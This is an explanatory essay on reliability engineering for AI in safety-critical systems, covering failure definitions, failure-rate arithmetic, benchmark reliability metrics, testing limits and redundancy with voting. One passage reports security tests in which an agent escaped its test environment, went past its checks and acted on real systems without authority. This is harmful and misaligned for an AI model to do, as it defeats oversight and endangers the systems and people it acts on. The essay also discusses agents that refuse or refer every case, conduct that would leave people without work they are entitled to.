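# Redundancy, fallback paths and human checkpoints for AI in safety-critical systems

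## What reliability engineers mean by failure, reliability and safety

Reliability engineering is the study of how often and why systems fail, and how to build them so that the failure of one part does little harm. It began with hardware and now includes software. The standard advice for a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill, injure or do comparable harm, is to assume that parts will fail and plan for it. Designers add redundancy (more paths from input to output than the job needs), fallback paths (planned routes from a detected problem to a safe condition or a reduced service) and human checkpoints (points where the system must wait for a person's decision). Companies now put AI models inside such systems. Some steer driverless taxis, and others run as software agents that pay invoices or make legally regulated decisions. Whether these safeguards still work in such systems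 depends largely on how AI models fail, and the engineers' vocabulary for failure fits AI only in part.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failure, error and fault, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites a bad value before using it.

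Suppose an aircraft maintenance department has an AI assistant that looks up repair procedures, and its library still holds one that the manufacturer has withdrawn. The old document is a fault, which stays dormant until a technician's question causes the assistant to retrieve it. The wrong text in the assistant's working memory is then an error. When the assistant presents the procedure as current, it has failed. The aircraft is still fine, and it stays fine if an inspector catches the mistake. The wrong answer is therefore a failure of the assistant but only an error within the larger system around it. Most safeguards in this field work by stopping such errors before they make the whole system fail.

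### Reliable is not the same as safe

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can be highly available but unreliable. For example, a server that goes down for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it cannot complete a two-hour job without a failure.

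Reliability and safety also differ, and confusing them has done more harm. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, which was expected. Following its requirements, the software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines early. The legs and the software were both reliable, in that they met their specifications, but the spacecraft still crashed.

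A shutoff valve on a gas line can be unreliable without being unsafe. If it repeatedly closes when nothing is wrong, the plant loses production, but nobody gets hurt. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, call this a safe failure, as opposed to a dangerous failure, where the valve stays open when it should close.

Leveson correctly concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which limits what redundancy can do. Better parts and more parts protect against parts that break, but not against a requirement that was wrong from the start. A second copy of the lander's software, fed the same signals, would also have shut down the engines.

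### The arithmetic

The failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures per hour of operation (or per mile, or per task). If λ is constant, the chance that an item runs for a time t without failing is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. For a real number, take The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group. It puts the rate at which a high-integrity shutoff valve develops dangerous faults that go unnoticed at 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a mean time between failures of about 476,000 hours, or 54 years, and a 98.2% chance of getting through one year. It does not mean that a valve lasts 54 years. Since exp(−1) is 0.37, only 37% of valves would get that far even at a constant rate, and the rate is constant only in the middle of an item's life, after the early defects have shown themselves and before it wears out.

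A shutoff valve is idle nearly all the time, so the useful measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. If technicians test the valve at intervals of length T, a hidden failure is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it has lasted T/2 when the next test finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about λT/2. With yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the valve's probability is 0.0092, or roughly one failure in 110 demands.

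The right measure depends on how often the system has to act. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies probability of failure on demand to systems that act no more than about once a year, and a failure rate per hour to those that act more often or all the time. The software that drives a robotaxi belongs in the second group, while a person who must approve a rare and very large payment is closer to the first.

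Parts combine in two basic ways. In series, every part must work:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

In parallel, one working part is enough:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Here is a small calculation with invented numbers. An automated task has ten steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. The whole task succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. Run two complete copies side by side and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.096², or 99.1%. Duplicate each step separately and the figure rises to 99.9%, because a failure in step three of one copy no longer wastes that copy's other nine steps. (All this supposes that something can tell which copy is right, which is the job of voting arrangements.)

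Both formulas also assume that the parts fail independently, and this matters a great deal for the parallel one. Under that formula, two of the valves above, placed in line so that either can stop the flow, would both fail about once in 10,000 demands. The 61508 Association calculates about once in 950, assuming that 10% of failures affect both valves for a shared reason, such as dirt in the pipe. Those shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the calculated probability that both fail. The independence assumption looks even weaker for AI, because agents built on the same model show a strong tendency to fail together.

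### How reliable is reliable enough

Civil aviation has the best-known target, usually quoted as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for airliners, applies the figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A catastrophic failure condition is a distinct way in which the aircraft's systems could cause multiple deaths.

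The number comes from a rough estimate for Concorde. In the 1960s, its British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed one per ten million hours for all system causes together. To avoid adding up every hazard, they later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided by a hundred, which gave one per billion hours for each condition. The FAA has kept the values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

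A second rule, arguably stricter than the numerical limit, is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Read literally, this rule would count two copies of one AI model as one part until someone shows that their failures are independent.

Process plants and many other industries use IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that grades protective functions into four safety integrity levels. The levels for functions that act on demand are as follows.

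| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The Association's workshop works through one such function from end to end. Pressure sensors feed a small computer, which closes the pair of valves when the pressure gets too high. The three stages are in series, and their failure probabilities are small enough to add: 0.000236 for the sensors, 0.0000019 for the computer and 0.00105 for the valves. The total is 0.00129, which gives a risk reduction factor of 777 and puts the function at level 2. The factor falls to 295 after the presenter allows for tests that miss some hidden faults and for more shared failures among the sensors. The valves contribute about four-fifths of the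 first total and the computer less than a five-hundredth. The computer's share is surprisingly small because the calculation counts only hardware failures.

### Random and systematic failures

Ladkin's *Systematic and random error in systems* (2018) quotes the definitions of random and systematic failure from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because the hardware has degraded. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. The standard classifies every failure as one or the other. Radiation that corrupts a memory chip fits naturally with wear in the random category, since both are physical faults with natural causes. Failures caused by programming mistakes are systematic, and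 so is the failure of a gas detector whose installers forgot to remove its protective cap.

Engineers can predict failure rates with reasonable accuracy only for random failures. A thousand valves wear out at a steady rate, whereas a design mistake causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur and none otherwise. The FAA therefore applies its numbers only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". It deals with mistakes in requirements and design through development assurance, which consists of planned checks on how the developers specified, built and tested the system. The checks are more rigorous where the consequences of failure are worse.

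An AI model's wrong answers are mostly systematic. Every copy of a trained model contains the same fixed numbers, so if a vision model misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume, a spare copy given the same image will miss the pedestrian too. Nothing has worn out, and restarting the model does not help. The mistake goes away only if someone retrains the model, changes the software around it or keeps such images from reaching it. Lundteigen and Rausand describe faults in valves and detectors that remain undiscovered and cause a failure whenever their trigger is present, and that description also fits these mistakes.

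Language models complicate this a little because operators usually run them with some randomness in the choice of words, so the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. The wrong answers are still systematic failures in the standard's sense, since no hardware has broken. Asking several times helps with errors caused by this randomness, but not with questions the model gets wrong nearly every time.

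Even if a model's failures are systematic, it can be described as "98% reliable" because, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain, failures look random when their triggers arrive at random. The percentage then describes the mixture of inputs as much as it describes the model. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a model misreads 1% of daytime scenes and 20% of night scenes. It fails on about 2% of scenes on a route with 5% night driving, but on 10.5% on a route that is half night driving, although the model hasn't changed. A failure rate for an AI system therefore means little without the system's operating envelope, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work and for which its reliability has been demonstrated.

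### When nobody can write down what "correct" is

A shutoff valve that must close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes 16. Leveson points out that without a requirement there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable. AI models often have no such requirement. Engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and the list of things a customer-service chatbot should never say is endless.

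Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. As a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable", and people may recognise one only from its consequences. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal decided the resulting dispute in 2024.

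In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose that a reliability claim must include a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

- The definition has to cover wrong results and also unacceptable ways of getting there, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of software tools.
- The envelope names the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools that the system relies on, and the amount of drift and hostile input it should withstand.
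- The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and it expires when the model, the data or the tools change.

Their worked example uses reports from companies testing driverless cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define failure as a disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode, and divide the number of disengagements by the miles driven. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but per thousand miles Waymo had 0.083 and Zoox had 0.593. Waymo therefore had about four times as many disengagements as Zoox but about one-seventh the rate. The data are too old to be a good guide to either company's cars today, but they show why failure counts need a record of exposure, in this case miles driven. Incident lists for AI agents rarely include one. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, their definition also misses cases where a car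 does something dangerous and nobody takes over.

They also sort failures into four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network or organisation around it. One incident can involve all four. In the security tests they describe, an agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the point where its checks should have stopped it, and acted on real systems without authority, while the people running the test monitored the environment too weakly. A definition of failure based only on the agent's final answer would have left out most of this.

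They also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or passes the case to a person, which is more doubtful. Declining is safer than inventing an answer, but an agent that referred every case would have a perfect record and do no work. It seems better to treat a refusal like the valve that closes too often, as a safe failure, and to count refusals and the problems they cause separately.

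### Unlawful decisions and large payments

None of these terms requires that anyone be hurt. Leveson, for example, counts financial losses as accidents. Avižienis and colleagues grade a failure by comparing its harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the two are similar, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are ruinous.

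Harm and benefit are easy to compare when both are measured in money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment agent saves $5 of clerical work on each invoice but can send $500,000 to the wrong account. The harm is 100,000 times the benefit, so this is a catastrophic failure in the technical sense, and it must happen less than once in 100,000 invoices for the agent to save more than it loses. The same reliability measures apply to the agent, which has a failure rate per invoice, and to the person who approves large transfers, who has a probability of failure on demand. If their failures are independent, multiplying the two gives the rate at which wrong transfers go through.

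Unlawful decisions need more care because they are harder to count than crashes. An applicant whom an automated system has wrongly refused may never find out, which makes the refusal what Avižienis and colleagues call an unsignalled failure. The measured rate will be too low unless someone audits a sample of decisions. Unlawful decisions also have no traditional target like aviation's, though the Concorde method can produce one. An insurer that makes a million decisions a year and will tolerate ten unlawful ones can allow a rate of 10⁻⁵ per decision. If its lawyers identify twenty distinct ways to break the law, an equal share for each is 5 × 10⁻⁷. These numbers are invented too, and the ten is the hardest to defend. The insurer has to choose it, and a court may not agree that any number above zero was tolerable.

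## How far testing can show that an AI system is reliable

A target such as ten unlawful decisions in a million is useful only if someone can check whether the system meets it. AI developers test extensively, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the percentage solved. That percentage leaves out much of what a safety engineer needs to know. A harder problem is that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation requires.

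### What a benchmark score leaves out

Two AI agents can have the same 80% success rate but differ in reliability. One may fail on the same tasks every time while the other fails at random, or one may misname a folder where the other deletes it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries and measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

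| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed formats and interfaces, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
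| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

For outcome consistency, the agent attempts each of T tasks several times. If p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed, the score is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

With five attempts per task, a task contributes 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while an agent that solves every task three times in five scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but the first is much easier to manage because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

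Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The researchers sort the N results into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence, c̄, with the share of its tasks that succeeded, ȳ:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) |ȳ − c̄|

where n is the number of results in the group. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure:

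discrimination = pairs in which the success had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers a person should check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It averages the squared gap between confidence and result, then subtracts that average from 1.

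### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general assistant work such as browsing the web and handling files. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

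Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness in word choice, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. In further runs, they reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the formats of data and tools, and injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

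Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while consistency hardly changed. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

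In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the group publishes its scores, still listed the same 15 agents. The newest used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The most accurate agent on the list solves 80% of tasks and scores 0.85 for outcome consistency. With five attempts per task, that implies that it both succeeded and failed on roughly a fifth of them. Its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The best compliance score on the list is 0.99, so even that agent broke a rule in about one task in a hundred.

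The flat trend in consistency is less worrying than it looks, because agents that always fail also score well under the formula. The least accurate agent on the list, at 17%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 50% accuracy scores 0.55. A model that goes from failing most tasks to passing most will tend to have mixed results in between, which lower its consistency score, and the two-year average partly reflects that. The level that the best agents have reached is more worrying. A system that gives inconsistent results on a fifth of its tasks, and whose confidence barely indicates which ones, is a poor candidate for unsupervised work with other people's money.

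### Whether more capable models will fix this

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, where a model would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. They say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect this to remain so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in whether their failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, where developers can debug them or put guardrails around them.

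In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two new models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

The argument from harder benchmarks is weaker. An invoice agent's job does not get harder when researchers write a new test, and a model could well come close to 100% on a fixed, narrow job. But "close to 100%" is too vague for a safety target. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks and one that fails once in ten million would probably both get a perfect score on a 165-task test.

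### Time horizons measure a different thing

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%, called the model's time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

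That is very fast progress, but a protective device that worked half the time would fail to meet even the lowest safety integrity level, which allows at most one failure in ten demands. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes and a 99.999% horizon of 1.4 seconds.

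These conversions are only a rough guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AIs was almost flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

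METR also publishes horizons at 80% success but none at 99%. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Few benchmarks have so few errors. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors, and when the Princeton group audited its own GAIA set-up, it found that agents could read the correct answers in a stored file or look them up on websites that host the benchmark.

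### Three divided by the number of trials

The figure of 300 tasks fits a simple rule, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

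Three hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails at most 1% of the time. One failure among the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6% (4.7/n for n trials). At the same confidence level, an agent that solved all 26 verified τ-bench tasks would have shown only that it fails on less than about 11% of tasks of that kind. Attempting each task five times would not lower this bound much, because repeating a task shows little about tasks outside the set.

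| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An agent succeeds on at least 99% of tasks | 300 tasks |
| A protective function fails at most once in 10,000 demands (the upper limit for level 4) | 30,000 demands |
| An insurer's system makes at most 10 unlawful decisions in a million (invented target) | 300,000 decisions |
| Driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than US drivers | 275 million miles |
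| A failure condition occurs at most once per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The testing in the last row is impractical even with many copies running in parallel, because ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix faults, do not avoid the need for excessive testing.

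In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no strong evidence either way about a program, which then runs for a time t without failing. The observer should put the chance that it survives a further time s at t/(t + s), which gives it even odds of lasting as long again. A year without failure is therefore decent evidence that the program will run for another week, but very weak evidence that it will run for another thousand years.

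*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, estimates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show only that they are no worse than human drivers, based on the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet could do it much sooner, but only by carrying passengers before the evidence is complete.

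The testing in the first three rows is more feasible for software agents, because running 300,000 simulated decisions costs little money. Checking the decisions is harder, because lawyers cannot review that many. If a language model reviews them instead, it must very rarely miss an unlawful decision, or a count of zero failures is not evidence that the agent is reliable. The simulated cases must also be drawn from the operating envelope in the proportions expected in use.

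### Multiplying errors over a long task

Long tasks seem to make matters much worse. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37% of the time. An agent that is to finish 99% of such tasks needs to succeed on 99.99% of steps. People often use this sum to argue that AI agents can never do long work reliably, which is hard to square with horizons of 27 hours.

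Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise the sum as applied to tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. They separate k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the remaining n − k, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e₁ is the error rate for key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate for the others. If k stops growing as the text gets longer and e₂ falls towards zero, extra length barely raises the chance of an error.

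Uneven error rates across steps do not by themselves make a long task more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten steps each fail 10% of the time and the other ninety never fail. The average error rate is still 1% per step, and the task succeeds 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, slightly less often than if every step had a 1% error rate. The argument depends on the number of hard steps levelling off as tasks get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis based on other people's experiments, and they leave extending it from tokens to an agent's actions for future work.

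METR's results for GPT-5 are better evidence that errors at each step are not independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each step carried the same independent risk of error, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results over repeated runs. Errors evidently cluster in particular tasks, so for a given average error rate, more of the other tasks finish without error than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

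Agents can also repair their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon and attributed its growth partly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. If an agent in the 100-step example caught and fixed nine errors in ten, its success rate would rise from 37% to 90%. But the agent has to notice the error, and the action has to be reversible. A failed test alerts the agent to a bug that it can then try to fix, but it may not notice that it has paid the wrong account, or be able to reverse the payment.

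The 37% figure is therefore a forecast only if the steps fail independently and no errors are repaired. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a chain of steps when errors cluster, but overestimates the reliability of a pair of valves when they have shared failures.

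### Why the evidence expires

All of these calculations describe one fixed system. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, data, tools, prompts, policies or workflows change. The operator should record each change and retest the parts it affects.

When an engineer changes part of a valve, they can usually tell which other parts are affected, since a new seal does not alter the spring. A trained model uses the same set of numbers to produce every answer, so retraining it to correct one mistake can change its answers to unrelated questions. Adding a sentence to the prompt likewise changes the input to every task.

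On the Princeton tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy when researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and between 82% and 100% when they changed data formats and tool interfaces. An operator who rewords a prompt, or whose supplier renames a database field, could therefore lose a substantial part of the tested performance even if the model stays the same. An agent that stores memories or updates itself may change without anyone intervening, and Pan and colleagues would treat each update it keeps as a new version that must requalify.

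Repairing a system also makes its earlier record harder to interpret. If an agent makes its first unlawful decision after 200,000 lawful ones and the developers retrain it, the earlier version made those 200,000 decisions. They are still relevant, since the new version probably resembles the old one, but nobody can say exactly how much they should count as evidence that the new version is reliable.

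Engineers can pool decades of records from thousands of identical valves, but AI models do not stay in use long enough to build up such records. The Princeton group added four new models to the final version of its study but had not been able to test Claude Opus 4.8, which was already out. An operator can preserve the evidence about a model by staying on an old version, but it then forgoes the improvements in newer ones. Even then, the evidence becomes less relevant as customers, regulations and connected software change.

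### Reaching rates that tests cannot show

Because testing cannot show that a model has a very low failure rate, a system that needs such a rate has to achieve it through safeguards around the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a payment system may make a dangerous error at most once in a million decisions. Testing the model alone would take three million flawless decisions, all on the same version. If the model instead makes a dangerous error at most once in a thousand decisions, and a separate check misses at most one in a thousand of those errors, the combined rate is also at most one in a million. Three thousand flawless trials of each part would support the two figures, though confidence that both hold would be slightly lower. The check can also be much simpler than the model. A fixed limit on the size of a payment takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify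 by reading them and which stay the same when the model changes.

Multiplying the model's error rate by the check's miss rate understates the risk if the check tends to miss the same cases that the model gets wrong. Showing by testing that both fail together less than once in a million decisions again takes three million trials. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for programs that several teams write separately to the same specification. They argued that experiments could not confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Designers therefore have to argue for independence from how the parts are built. For example, they can point out that a payment limit reads only the amount and ignores the model's reasoning.

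## Redundancy: spare channels, voting and standby

The simplest safeguard against a part that fails is another part that can do its job. Engineers call each complete path from input to output a channel, and redundancy means having spare channels. Suppose a company uses an AI model to read invoices. If it runs the model on three servers when one could handle the work, it has redundancy, because the work continues if a server breaks. Replacing two of the copies with models from other developers would add diversity, which means building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share a fault. A backup is a substitute that may do less than the original, such as an old rule-based program that reads only standard invoices and runs only when the models are down. A single server twice as powerful as the work requires is only over-capacity, since it can handle extra invoices but nothing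 takes over if it breaks.

### Two channels can disagree, three can vote

A ship's navigator with two chronometers that show different times knows that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the navigator can discard the one that differs from the other two. The designers of the Space Shuttle's computers used the same threshold. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* reports a requirement to catch every failure in flight-critical functions whenever three or more computers were running.

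Suppose that each of three channels works with probability R, that they fail independently, and that a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. All three work with probability R³. Exactly two can work in three different ways, each with probability R²(1 − R). The chance of a correct majority is therefore

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

| Reliability of one channel | Reliability of two-out-of-three voting |
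|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 |

Majority voting helps most when the channels are already reliable. If each of three channels is right 99% of the time, voting cuts failures from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. If each is right 90% of the time, it cuts them only from one in ten to one in 36. Below 50%, voting does harm because the majority is usually wrong. This matters for AI because a model with good average accuracy may still be right only 40% of the time on some unusual type of case, and a vote among three such models would do worse on those cases than one model alone.

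If a hardware channel's reliability falls over time as exp(−λt), it reaches 0.5 at t = 0.69/λ. After that, three channels with majority voting are less likely to be working than one. Without repairs, the three-channel system's mean time to failure is only 5/(6λ), against 1/λ for a single channel, so triplication suits a flight of a few hours better than years of unattended service.

The voter can fail too, and it is in series with everything else:

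R(system) = R(voter) × (3R² − 2R³)

If three channels each have a reliability of 0.99 and the majority voter has a reliability of 0.999, the system's reliability is 0.9987, and the voter causes about three-quarters of the remaining failures. Voting beats a single channel of reliability R only if the voter's reliability exceeds 1/(3R − 2R²), which is 0.926 when R is 0.9. Designers often accept a single voter anyway because a majority circuit is far simpler than the computers whose outputs it compares. The computer that guided the Saturn rockets had three voters as well as three channels.

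### Missed trips and needless trips

Shutdown systems in process plants only have to either trip the process (shut it down) or let it run. A channel fails dangerously if it misses a real emergency and safely if it signals a needless trip, though restarting after a trip has its own hazards. Engineers name the voting logic after the number of channels that must signal a trip. In one-out-of-two logic, either channel can shut the plant down. Two-out-of-two logic requires both, and two-out-of-three requires a majority.

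The same logic applies to AI models that check payments. In the table, p is the chance that a channel misses a real problem and s is the chance that it objects without cause. The last two columns use an invented example of 10,000 payments, 100 of them wrong, checked by models that err independently with p = 5% and s = 2%.

| Objections needed to block a payment | Chance of a miss | Chance of a needless block | Wrong payments sent | Good payments held |
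|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only model's | p | s | 5 | 198 |
| One out of two | p² | about 2s | 0.25 | 392 |
| Two out of two | about 2p | s² | 9.75 | 4 |
| Two out of three | about 3p² | about 3s² | 0.7 | 12 |

With two channels, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Adding a third channel reduces both, so two-out-of-three logic is attractive where trips are expensive.

Names such as "two-out-of-two" are easy to get backwards because they depend on which action the models are voting on. If both models must approve a payment, either one can block it, so the arrangement is two-out-of-two for paying but one-out-of-two for blocking. The opposite arrangement sends the payment unless both models object, and it lets through almost twice as many wrong payments as one model alone. An instruction that "the two models must agree" could mean either arrangement.

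The best logic depends on what the errors cost. If each held payment takes $10 of a clerk's time, letting either of two models block a payment is cheaper than two-out-of-three voting when a wrong payment costs more than about $8,000. Below that, voting is cheaper, provided the third model costs little to run. All of this arithmetic holds only if the models err independently, which is doubtful for AI.

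### Standby, and the spare that nobody has tried

A payment can usually wait, but when a function has to continue, a spare channel must take over. A hot standby runs all the time alongside the active channel, while a cold standby stays off until someone or something starts it.

Cold standby can be more reliable than running two channels together, because a spare that is switched off wears out more slowly or not at all. Suppose λt = 0.1 for a mission. Two channels running together both fail with probability (1 − exp(−0.1))² = 0.0091. If the spare stays off and cannot fail before it starts, the system succeeds with probability exp(−λt)(1 + λt), so it fails with probability 0.0047, about half as often. This assumes that the system always detects the first failure and that the spare always starts. If the spare fails to start one time in 20, the system's failure probability rises to 0.0092, slightly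 higher than with both channels running.

A spare that nobody uses can also be broken for months without anyone knowing. Like the idle shutoff valve, it is unavailable for about λT/2 of the time, where T is the interval between tests. In an invented example, a company keeps a second developer's model as a standby for its payment agent, and something disables that path once in five years on average, perhaps because the access key expires, the developer retires the model, or someone changes the format of the instructions. The standby is unavailable about 10% of the time with a yearly test and 0.2% with a weekly one. The test has to use realistic invoices, since checking only that the model replies would miss a standby that now misreads the currency. Sending the standby a small share of the real work would test it continuously.

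When two spares are tested on the same day, each is most likely to have a hidden fault just before the next test, so their riskiest periods coincide. The average chance that both are out is therefore (λT)²/3, where λ is each spare's failure rate and T is the time between tests. This is higher than the (λT/2)² obtained by multiplying their individual averages. Testing them half an interval apart cuts the average chance that both are out by three-eighths without adding any tests.

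### How airliners do it

An airliner cannot switch off its flight controls in the air, so its computers have to reject wrong commands and keep the aircraft flying. Airbus and Boeing solved this problem in different ways.

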